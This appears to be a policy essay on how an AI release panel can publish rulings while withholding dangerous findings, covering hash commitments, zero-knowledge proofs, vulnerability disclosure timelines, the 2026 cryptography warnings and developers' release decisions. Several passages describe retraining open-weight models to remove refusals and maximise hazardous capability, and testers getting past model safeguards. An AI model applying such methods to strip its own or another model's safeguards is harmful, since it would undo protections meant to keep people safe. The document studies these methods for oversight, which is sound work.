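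Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In Gidney (2026), *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, he explains that he had planned to publish in the usual way until he met objections. He thought computers able to carry out the attack were unlikely to exist within years, but he put the chance above 10%, and some companies could not replace their cryptography that quickly. The proof was a compromise. The team did not expect the secret to survive the year, because one of its earlier papers on a different problem had already explained a key technique. Schrottenloher had read the earlier papers and worked out the secret from them.

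Gidney now opposes the method and concludes, "We should just publish openly." His three reasons would apply even to a better-kept secret. First, announcing a hidden solution attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Gidney mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, criminals and governments learn from a proof exactly who has the secret, and they may use force to get it.

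Google's case for the method is still reasonable in one respect, because Gidney's first two reasons, and most of his third, count against announcing any withheld result, with or without a proof. If Google had published only its resource estimates, rivals would still have learned that an attack needing fewer resources was possible and who had found it, though the proof made them more certain that the attack existed. Silence would have avoided all three problems, but it would have left defenders planning with estimates that were far too high. Gidney prefers full publication and thinks the proof's benefits were negligible.

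The experience shows how little control Google had over the secret. Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to withhold their attacks in the same way, but the first researcher to match theirs chose not to. If several groups can find a secret, it lasts only until one of them publishes it. The experience doesn't show how long such a secret would last in general, because Google's earlier paper gave away much of this one. Other specialists were also already working on the problem, including a Chinese team that released a related design within days of Google's announcement, so Schrottenloher might have reached his result without the publicity.

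Publication itself helped security planners, who no longer had to rely on Google's checking program. Ivezic (2026) argues in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that they could now inspect working circuits and use the resource estimates with confidence.

Progress then became much faster. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, describe an open contest where more than a hundred participants and their AI agents improved circuits for the same step. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's. The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its gates, and by 26 July the best score was more than 50% below Google's. Long and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison, since the contest set a slightly different task and counted resources differently. Google's actual resource counts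 may also be lower than the upper limits it proved. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) gives the same caution about its own comparison with Google. Whatever the exact margin, defenders who kept using the March estimate would soon have been out of date.

### What a panel could prove

Google's claim suited a zero-knowledge proof unusually well because the secret was a computer file, a program could test it, and Google was claiming little more than that the file passed the test. Few of a release panel's findings have these features, though some test scores do.

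Suppose a panel has 200 secret questions on a dangerous subject, and its capability threshold is 120 correct answers. Before testing, it publishes one hash of the questions and answer key and another of the model's weights. A checking program then runs the model on the questions, marks the answers, and reports only that the score was at least 120. A cryptographic proof of this run would show readers that the committed model reached the threshold on the committed test, without revealing the questions or the exact score.

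They still would not know whether the test measures danger. The 200 questions might come from a school chemistry exam, or the threshold might be far too low. A proof cannot settle this, so someone has to read the questions and judge them. The panel might also have run ten tests and proved the result of only one. It can rule this out by committing to all its tests in advance and reporting the outcome of each.

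A proof of a low score is weaker still. A high score shows that the model can answer the questions, but a model with the same ability can score low if the testers ask badly or the developer has trained it to refuse. Since anyone can retrain open weights, a panel that approves a release based on a low score needs evidence of how hard the testers tried to get answers.

The decisive evidence in the imaginary refusal was a trial with volunteers, and a cryptographic proof would add very little to it. The proof could show that someone calculated the averages correctly from a hidden table of results, but not that the volunteers existed, that they were untrained, or that the comparison group had a fair chance.

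Researchers are working on the computing side of the problem. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites systems for proving a neural network's predictions, its accuracy and how it was trained, as well as the outputs of large language models. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) considers their use in running machine-learning systems. The computation required is likely to be a serious obstacle, because a large model performs billions of calculations for every word it generates, and each one adds to the work of producing the proof.

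The table compares the two tools with an outside reviewer, for claims that a panel might want to make.

| Claim | Hash commitment | Zero-knowledge proof | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The annex has not changed since the ruling.** | Yes, for anyone who later sees it | Not needed | Yes, if the reviewer kept the hash |
| **The model passed the threshold on a secret test.** | No | Yes, if a program can mark the test and the checking program is sound | Yes, if readers trust the reviewer |
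| **Volunteers did better with the model.** | No | Only that the calculations are right | Yes, within the limits of the trial's records |
| **The test measures danger.** | No | No | The reviewer can give an opinion |

For most panels, a competent reviewer would therefore be cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof and could answer more of the public's questions. A proof might be worth the expense if the two sides can't agree on a reviewer, for example if one government wanted to convince a rival that a model was dangerous without handing over the test. Gidney's objections would still apply, since anyone who wants to steal such a model could also learn from a convincing proof that it can help with weapons.

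Hash commitments take almost no effort, so a panel could use them in every ruling. The panel should hash each part of the annex separately, with a different random number for each, because checking a single hash of the whole annex would require publishing all of it. It should also hash its test questions and threshold before testing begins, so that a reviewer can later confirm that the panel did not adjust them to fit the result.

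If the panel approves a release, it can print the hash of the weights in its ruling. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it is the version the panel tested. The British centre examining Huawei's source code could not confirm that the equipment in use ran the code it had examined. The ruling has to state exactly which files the panel hashed and how, because otherwise a harmless change of file format would look the same as a substituted model. Google's published hashes changed between two versions of its paper, although the circuits stayed the same, because Babbush and colleagues had switched from hashing the processed data to hashing the original files. They explained the change and kept the old method available.

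## Choosing when to publish and when to reveal the rest

Publishing the hash of a closed annex commits a panel to the annex's contents, but not to a date for opening it. The panel still has to decide whom to tell before the public, what to put in its first statement, and when to reconsider each item it withheld. Software security researchers have argued about these questions for decades and now have a fairly standard practice.

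### How researchers disclose a software flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program could publish it at once, which helps attackers, or tell only the program's maker, which might do nothing for years. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise, and it usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and reports it privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
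2. The maker checks the report and judges how serious the flaw is. If many companies' products share it, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University contacts everyone who has to act.
3. They set a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center normally allows 45 days from the first attempt to contact the maker. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, allows 90.
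4. The maker writes a fix and distributes it.
5. The maker tells the public which product has the flaw and how to update it. The finder often holds back the technical details a little longer. If the maker met the deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.
6. If the maker misses the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero cuts the 90 days to seven.

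Without a deadline, a maker could save money by leaving a flaw unfixed. In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw to the maker, it publicly names the product and the date when the deadline expires, so users know when they will hear more. The notice gives no technical detail.

Disclosing a software flaw after a set delay depends on a fix being available. Once most users have installed it, the details are of little use to an attacker and may help other programmers avoid the same mistake. A weapon design has no maker to notify and no update to install, so publishing it after 90 days may be as dangerous as publishing it on the first day. A treatment or a means of detection might eventually reduce the danger, but nobody can promise one by a deadline.

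If a panel's testers get past the safeguards of an AI model that runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can change the model for every user at once, so the panel could follow the six steps. If the model's weights will be open, the warning has to reach the developer before the release.

Flaws in encryption are a difficult middle case. Replacements often exist, but a huge number of organisations have to install them. A new system also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so publishing an attack could expose old secrets even after everyone has switched.

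### The lattice papers of 30 November

Researchers spent days in November 2026 speculating about a "bombshell" discovery in encryption, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography*, Tangermann (2026) describes social media claims that an AI had broken RSA-2048, one of the most common encryption standards.

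The papers Anthropic published on 30 November were less alarming. They were about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards designed to resist quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a faster quantum attack on some of the underlying problems, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses.

Anthropic had sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, so they could publish their own verdict the same day as Anthropic, as part of a new panel of 21 experts called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) named the two standards concerned and explained that the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. Even against the smallest keys, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.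 The assessment also listed what Anthropic had not found, including any better attack by ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems.

In its assessment, CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon and advised organisations to choose the highest security level they could support. But it still advised them to keep moving to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the old systems with far fewer resources. A reader in charge of a company's computers could act on this advice without understanding lattices.

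Because the papers were public, other people could explain them too. The next day, Ryan (2026) published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, which covered questions users were likely to ask, such as whether the result broke the standards and what to do if they already used the standards. Ryan works at Trail of Bits, the company that had forged Google's proof, so he was unlikely to accept a laboratory's claims without checking them.

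Publishing this result posed very little risk, since nobody could use the attack. Anthropic had made a similar choice in July, when it described two other attacks openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that neither affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that one of them was easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the keys. An attack that worked on real systems would be just as easy to check but much more dangerous to publish.

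### The warnings of 2 December

Two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, made a different announcement. It told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. The agency called these discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" in its release, which Tsai (2026) quotes with several early reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

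The same day, NSA and two other US agencies told a wider audience in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The messages are compatible, because both would fit a threat that is immediate but not widespread, or widespread but not immediate. But few people read a press release that closely, and those who do will wonder which half of the phrase the officials meant to deny, so a panel should deny only one thing at a time.

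Neither notice identified the discoveries, but an edited list of affected algorithms was available within hours because NSA had also published guidance for operators. The guidance listed which algorithms to look for in their systems and which ones they could use as a stopgap. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains the cryptographic software of a major programming language, compared this guidance with the agency's earlier advice and concluded that the discovery probably weakened one widely used family of algorithms. Valsorda also inferred what kind of computer the attack would need. No official has confirmed either guess.

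NSA could not easily have avoided leaving such clues. Operators can't replace everything at once, so they need to know what to replace first. Any useful order of priority shows where the danger is, and the agency could have hidden the subject only by giving worse advice. It may have judged that faster repairs justified giving a clue about the direction, which is defensible. But once it had published that clue, it gained little by leaving everyone else to guess, since a capable attacker could read the same guidance.

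### How the guessing went

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal", and that readers should assume it affected a much wider range of systems than Valsorda had inferred. Prince then walked this back and told people to follow NSA's guidelines, which Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, calls "not very clear". Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Even the existence of a warning was a clue, because such a message from NSA was "quite rare", as one cryptographer told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

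The people best placed to correct the rumours said little. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that academic cryptographers stayed largely silent and that, as he understands it, those who knew the details had sworn secrecy. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December but didn't link to it from its home page. In the statement, NIST expressed confidence in the new standards, but Soghoian thinks it meant only that the published lattice research didn't threaten them. He worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades, which costs more than a planned change and can bring down important systems.

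On the same day, the British government did rather better. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. He wouldn't name the algorithms, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the threat. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes his advice that people "should not worry about their bank account security". He told ordinary readers what they most wanted to know, and gave attackers almost nothing beyond confirmation that the discovery worked.

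On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that NSA had been referring to weaknesses their researchers had found separately. Their joint statement said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards and had no connection with the lattice papers. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and did not say when they would reveal any of this.

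*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statement as part of a coordinated effort to avoid repeating that week's chaotic warnings. The statement seems to have reassured some readers. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) took it as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent.

The table compares what readers could do with each text.

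| Text | An ordinary user could | A specialist could | A misuser could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lattice papers and CIRG's assessment, 30 November** | Keep moving to the new standards and choose stronger settings | Check the mathematics and try to improve the attack | A complete method that nobody can afford to use |
| **US notices and guidance, 2 December** | Start replacing older encryption, without knowing how urgent it was | Guess which algorithms were weak, but not confirm it | That an attack exists, and probably where to look |
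| **British briefing, 3 December** | Stop worrying about bank accounts | Separate the discovery from the lattice papers | That the discovery is valid |
| **Joint company statement, 5 December** | Trust the new standards | Check almost nothing | That two laboratories found weaknesses separately, so a third might |

The largest difference is that independent experts had read the lattice papers before publication and were free to discuss them. Only the companies and governments involved vouched for the secret discoveries. Whitehouse came closest to giving a second opinion, but his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner. A panel that can't publish an alarming secret for everyone to check can still brief an outside reviewer two weeks before it publishes its ruling and let that person report on the day the ruling comes out.

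### Ruling things out

When officials don't say which systems a danger affects, each reader assumes it affects the one they care about most. Officials can end some rumours by naming systems that are not affected. The Financial Times reported that the companies' research had not broken RSA-2048, and by 7 December Tangermann had described the contrary claims as apparently overblown.

Financial markets were harder to calm. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that bitcoin fell by more than ten percent on 3 December, to under $51,000. According to The Rupture Brief, it rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the joint statement, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Tangermann's later article gives a price of around $46,500, about a fifth lower than a week before. Bitcoin had already been falling for months, so its price is a poor measure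 of how well the statements worked. But its owners had good reason to stay nervous, because the companies had not said whether the mathematics behind bitcoin was affected.

Each exclusion also shortens an attacker's search. Suppose eight families of algorithms are in common use, and an attacker knows that one of them is weak. If officials rule out six, the attacker has two left to study. Ruling out an old system in wide use gives away more than saying that the new standards were unaffected. That statement gave attackers little, because NSA had already told everyone to move to the new standards. It also met a pressing need, since defenders had to know that the replacements were sound.

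A panel should therefore choose all its exclusions before the first announcement. If it answers questions one at a time, it may rule out three systems and then say "no comment" about the fourth, a mistake the Atomic Energy Commission used to make. It could rule out the things that would cause the most needless fear, then answer every further question with the same sentence. It must also brief everyone who knows the secret on what they may say, since a well-meant warning from one of them can undo the plan.

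### The toxin that seemed untreatable

Withholding details can also leave a mistake uncorrected. In October 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, a very powerful natural poison. Existing treatments did not seem to work against it. After consulting several US government agencies, the scientists withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an effective treatment was available.

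That was a reasonable choice if they were right about the treatment. But in June 2015 researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an existing treatment did neutralise the toxin, and they doubted that it was a wholly new type. Other government scientists had published the sequence in December 2014. For about 20 months before the June report, the scientific record had described a poison without a remedy, which is alarming for doctors and could interest a poisoner.

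The missing sequence probably explains only part of the delay, because other laboratories also needed samples and time to test them. Still, the condition for publishing was partly circular. The scientists would reveal the sequence once a treatment existed, but outsiders with the sequence could have seen sooner that the toxin resembled known ones and that existing treatments were worth retesting. Sharing the sequence privately with a second secure laboratory early on would have allowed a check without publication. A release panel that withholds a test because a model seems uniquely dangerous should likewise have someone else repeat the test before treating the result as fact.

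### A schedule for opening the annex

A panel could prevent some of these problems by setting a review date for every item in its annex when it writes the ruling. It should also list events that would prompt an earlier review. The periods suggested here are judgements, except for the 90-day and 30-day periods, which come from software disclosure.

| Withheld material | Events that trigger an early review | First fixed review | If nobody makes a case for secrecy |
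|---|---|---|---|
| **A way past the safeguards of a model on the developer's servers** | The developer fixes it | 90 days | The panel publishes it 30 days later |
| **Commercial secrets** | The developer publishes them or gives consent | One year | The panel publishes them |
| **A flaw that many organisations must repair** | The most important users have repaired it, or someone else publishes it | Six months | An outside reviewer decides |
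| **Details that would help someone make a weapon** | A defence appears, someone else publishes them, or new evidence casts doubt on the finding | Six months, then every year | They stay closed, the panel announces that the review is overdue, and an outside reviewer takes it over |

At each review, whoever wants continued secrecy should have to argue for it again in writing, and someone else should decide whether to allow it. The written argument would explain what harm publication could do now, why public sources don't already make that harm possible, and why the panel couldn't release part of the withheld material or a fuller gist. The panel would then publish the dates of this review and the next, and the ground for any continued secrecy.

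The US government has used a similar rule for old secrets. Under a 2009 executive order, historically valuable classified records become public automatically after 25 years unless an agency justifies an exemption, which it can do for information that would help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The last row of the table follows the same reasoning. A forgotten deadline should not be enough to publish a weapon design, and if the panel forgets to publish something, it can correct that later.

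An intelligence agency should be able to argue for keeping a finding secret, but it shouldn't make the decision. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had already shut down the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed rules that would give it a "first look" at future findings. An agency that reads other countries' messages may benefit from a weakness that endangers everyone else's messages.

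The schedule gives mixed results when applied to past cases. For the toxin, the first review would have been due in April 2014. The scientists would probably have argued successfully for keeping the sequence closed, but they would have had to say whether anyone independent had tested the existing treatments. That might have brought the correction forward by a year. The review dates alone would have been too slow in two other cases. A rival matched Google's withheld circuits after two months, and the advisory board reversed itself on the bird flu papers within about four months, after receiving new information. The early triggers would have prompted an earlier review in both cases.

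A trigger should start a review, not automatic publication of the annex, because publishing the panel's version could still confirm that an outsider's account is correct, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. The panel also has to screen the passage again alongside anything published since the ruling.

A first review of the secret weaknesses in encryption might come in June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have finished replacing their own systems. Many other organisations will still be exposed then. Britain's timetable, for example, gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The reviewer would probably keep the method secret in June but consider naming the affected algorithms, so that slower organisations could stop guessing which ones they are. There is also an argument for acting sooner, because two laboratories had already found weaknesses independently, and the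 companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

The schedule works least well for weapon details that no defence would make safe to publish. The panel may renew their secrecy every year for the same good reason, until the review becomes a formality. Changing the reviewer every few years would help, but more people would then know the secret. Outsiders can also infer from an unexpected review that something has changed, so the panel should hold triggered reviews quietly and report them on the next fixed date, unless it has decided to publish something or needs to correct a mistake in the ruling.

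## Drafting a ruling on the release of an AI model's weights

A panel writing its first ruling on a model's weights could start from the explanations developers have published for their own decisions. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to weaken the hacking ability of a model whose weights it planned to publish.

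### OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before the release. The first was whether someone could retrain the larger model to reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

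In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them. They assumed an attacker with expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not build such a model from scratch. This retraining was necessary because the version meant for release refused to answer a set of questions about biological threats, and so scored about zero. The retrained version beat the experts' approximate score of 20% on the same questions.

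On average, the retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. In outside tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than a leading open model. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological ability of open models without advancing it much. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival open models, so they underestimated how dangerous those could become. This error was on the cautious side, because it made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly stronger than the last, could take open models to a dangerous level.

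OpenAI seems right to have described its training method only in outline and to have withheld the retrained copies. It also left out its threshold for "High", which was a more important omission. METR (2025) reviewed the method and asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, which it did not share. The o3 model had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so it mattered a lot how OpenAI would treat the fourth. Outsiders could see that gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, but not how far o3 was from the threshold.

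METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI listed which ones it had adopted and which it had not in an appendix to the model card, which is a good way to record rejected advice. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table shows eight, probably because METR considered one only partly addressed. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and it could recommend only steps OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its account, and OpenAI had METR remove a comparison with an unpublished draft. METR disclosed the removal.

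### Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, mainly ones that maintain important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this restriction largely to the model's hacking skills, which can help defenders find and repair flaws but can also help attackers exploit them. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic still judged those risks low. It also admitted that it relies increasingly on subjective opinion to judge what models can do, because Mythos Preview scores close to the maximum on many tests.

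Anthropic therefore published an outcome and many findings, but no standard for getting from the findings to the outcome. A reader can't tell how much hacking ability would have been acceptable. This is understandable for a company facing a new danger, since a threshold written in a hurry might have been worse than none. But if a panel did the same, the next applicant would have to guess what it would accept.

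Much of the evidence was also impossible to check, because Carlini and colleagues had to withhold the details of unrepaired flaws. They published hashes of the withheld documents and promised to reveal the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

Outsiders could still test the broad claim. The British government's AI Security Institute had access to the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined published results from about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months.

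The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic's programme also provided up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people may simply have been searching harder. In curl, which is heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw.

Anthropic's announcement had claimed a leap in both abilities. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Anthropic had been most worried about the ability to build complete attacks. A ruling should state from the start which ability decided the case, provided that it is safe to name such a broad category.

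### Moonshot's weakened model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, at a time of growing fears about AI-driven hacking, as Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reported. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse of the weights, which it planned to publish by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives its scores on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

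- 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts
- 81% for the released version
- 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3
- 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

Moonshot held that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and stated that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the rare comparison of a model with and without such cuts, but notes that they lowered its score by only 9.5 points and that outsiders can't check how it compares with closed models because that test is private.

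Publishing the weights would let anyone test the released model, but outsiders would still have to take Moonshot's word for the effect of the cuts, because only Moonshot has the version trained without them. The cuts lowered the model's score from just above that of DeepSeek's model to just below it, by Moonshot's figures. That might reassure someone who considers only marginal risk, but the released model still scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched only in July, so this may be an example of the gradual climb that Wallace and colleagues warned about.

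| | OpenAI, gpt-oss | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | The imagined attacker, test scores, expert baselines and rejected advice | The reason for the restriction, many test results and hashes of withheld reports | The release principle and scores with and without the cuts |
| **Withheld** | The retrained copies, details of the training and the numerical threshold | Details of unrepaired flaws, and the model itself | The version trained without the cuts |
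| **Hard to check** | How close the model came to "High" | How much ability would have been acceptable | The effect of the cuts, and the comparison with closed models |

### What to report about a dangerous test

Reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities often give too little information for anyone else to judge whether the tests were rigorous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, addresses this problem with a reporting standard of 28 criteria in six categories, along with examples of good reporting. Developers can use the standard as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade developers' reports.

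*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the standard. It notes that several developers already share many details privately with bodies such as government safety institutes, but argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

Some of the details that would satisfy a critic could also help someone misuse the model. The panel could therefore go through the checklist twice, first for the closed annex, where every answer should be complete, and then for the public ruling. Where a public answer has to be vaguer, the panel should mark what it has left out, and the outside reviewer should confirm that the full answer is in the annex.

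Much about a test can be safe to publish even when its questions are not. Wallace and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's tests had 52 questions based on procedures not available online, and that 12 experts took it, all with relevant doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience. The baseline was the score at the experts' 80th percentile. On another test, the baseline was the experts' most common answer to each question, which was right 80% of the time. "Expert level" can therefore mean different things within one study, so a ruling needs to explain which experts it means and how it summarised their results.

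### Why a refusal and an approval hide different things

If a ruling refuses release, the public doesn't get the weights, so a description of a weakness in the model's safeguards is of limited use to them. The ruling is more dangerous if it shows that the dangerous ability is feasible, which may encourage others to build it, or if it shows how strong the model is, which makes its weights more attractive to thieves.

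Once a release is approved, anyone can download the model and measure its strength, so hiding the overall result achieves little. But someone who wants to misuse the model can immediately try any weakness the ruling describes, and the developer can't repair the copies people already have. Drafters can therefore be fairly open about what the model can do, but must be careful in describing how its restrictions might fail.

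This reasoning has at least two problems. First, defenders sometimes need to know how strong a withheld model is. When Anthropic published a lot about Mythos Preview's hacking ability, rivals and thieves learned what was possible, but software companies also learned that they needed to prepare. Second, a weakness in a model whose release is refused may also exist in a model that is already public or soon will be. AISI has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and The Decoder quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". So if a weakness might apply to other models, a panel should protect it just as carefully in a refusal as in an approval.

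If a model is tested after its launch but before its weights are published, the developer can still act on what testers find. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as still to come. A panel could insist on a longer interval than this.

### An invented case

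Suppose a company called Lowmoor applies on 1 July to publish the weights of a model called Sedge-4. Testers first try to make the model as capable as a determined misuser could, then score it from 0 to 100 in five hazard areas. Twenty specialists take the same test in each area. The range after the model's score is a 95% confidence interval.

| Hazard area | Threshold | Median specialist | Sedge-4 | Best open model on 1 January |
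|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | 60 | 62 | 66 (61–71) | 52 |
| **Chemical weapons** | 60 | 64 | 48 (43–53) | 46 |
| **Cyberattacks** | 70 | 75 | 67 (62–72) | 66 |
| **Large-scale deception** | 50 | 53 | 41 (35–47) | 40 |
| **Acting without human control** | 40 | 80 | 22 (15–29) | 20 |

The panel refuses a release if, in any one area, the top of the model's range reaches the threshold and the model's score is at least five points above that of the best open model on 1 January. The panel keeps that comparison date for the whole year so that developers can't justify a series of releases by claiming that each adds only a small step to the one before. Fixing the date doesn't help with models published by companies outside the panel's control.

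Sedge-4 fails on biology because even the bottom of its score range is above the threshold and it beats the best open model by 14 points. Its range for cyberattacks also reaches the threshold, but it beats the best open model by only one point. Its scores in the other areas are below their thresholds.

### The refusal

The panel first writes each finding for its own use, then decides how to publish it.

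| Area | Internal sentence | Public sentence | Closed annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | "Sedge-4 scored 66 (61–71) against a threshold of 60. One skill explains most of its 14-point lead over the best open model." | "Allowing for uncertainty, Sedge-4 crossed the threshold in at least one of the two weapons areas. There it would add substantially to what people can do with open models." | Scores, questions, the skill, and the name of the open model |
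| **Chemical weapons** | "Sedge-4 scored 48 (43–53), well below the threshold of 60." | The same sentence as for biological weapons | Scores, questions, and the fact that chemistry was below the threshold |
| **Cyberattacks** | "Sedge-4 scored 67 (62–72) and may have reached the threshold of 70, but the best open model scored 66." | "In cyberattacks, the release would add little to what people can do with open models." | Scores, questions, and how close both models came to the threshold |
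| **Large-scale deception** | "Sedge-4 scored 41 (35–47), below the threshold of 50." | "Sedge-4 was below the threshold for large-scale deception." | Scores and questions |
| **Acting without human control** | "Sedge-4 scored 22 (15–29), below the threshold of 40." | "Sedge-4 was below the threshold for acting without human control." | Scores and questions |

The panel combines the two weapons areas in the public ruling so that it doesn't direct potential misusers to one of them. The public loses some information, but the same standard applies to both areas, and failing either would lead to the same refusal. The panel tells Lowmoor privately which area it failed so that the company can dispute the finding or fix the problem. The public text also omits the comparison with specialists, since describing the model as "better than a typical specialist" would make its weights more attractive to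 thieves.

With the public findings in place, the rest of the ruling might read like this. It includes every item on the list drawn from the P3CO cases.

> On 1 September the panel refused Lowmoor permission to publish the weights of Sedge-4. The panel refuses a release if, allowing for uncertainty, the model may have reached the threshold in any hazard area and would add substantially there to what people could do with the open models available on 1 January. Each threshold is slightly below a typical specialist's score, except for acting without human control, where it is half that score because the panel wants an earlier warning. The nine members who heard the case had experience in biology, chemistry, computer security, social science and law, and none had a financial interest in Lowmoor or its competitors. They relied on tests by two independent laboratories, the results of 20 specialists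 in each area, and comparisons with open models. The laboratories tested the most capable version they could produce, as well as the one Lowmoor wants to publish. With the weights, hospitals could use the model on patient records without sending them to another company, and universities could study how it works. Lowmoor's safeguards would not make the release acceptable, because anyone who held the weights could remove them. Lowmoor could instead provide most of the benefit by giving hospitals and universities supervised access on secure computers, though at a higher cost and to fewer people. The panel sets no conditions, because it has refused the release. One member would have approved it. She expects other developers to publish models of similar ability within months, so she thinks refusal will delay the danger only briefly while denying patients a benefit now. The majority thinks that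 even a short delay gives governments time to prepare. The panel is withholding an annex of about 70 pages. About 50 contain test questions, scores and laboratory notes that would help someone misuse this or another model, about 15 describe Lowmoor's commercially confidential training methods, and the rest identify testers, who could face threats. Some of the withheld results favour Lowmoor, but they do not concern the area that decided the case. The panel will reconsider 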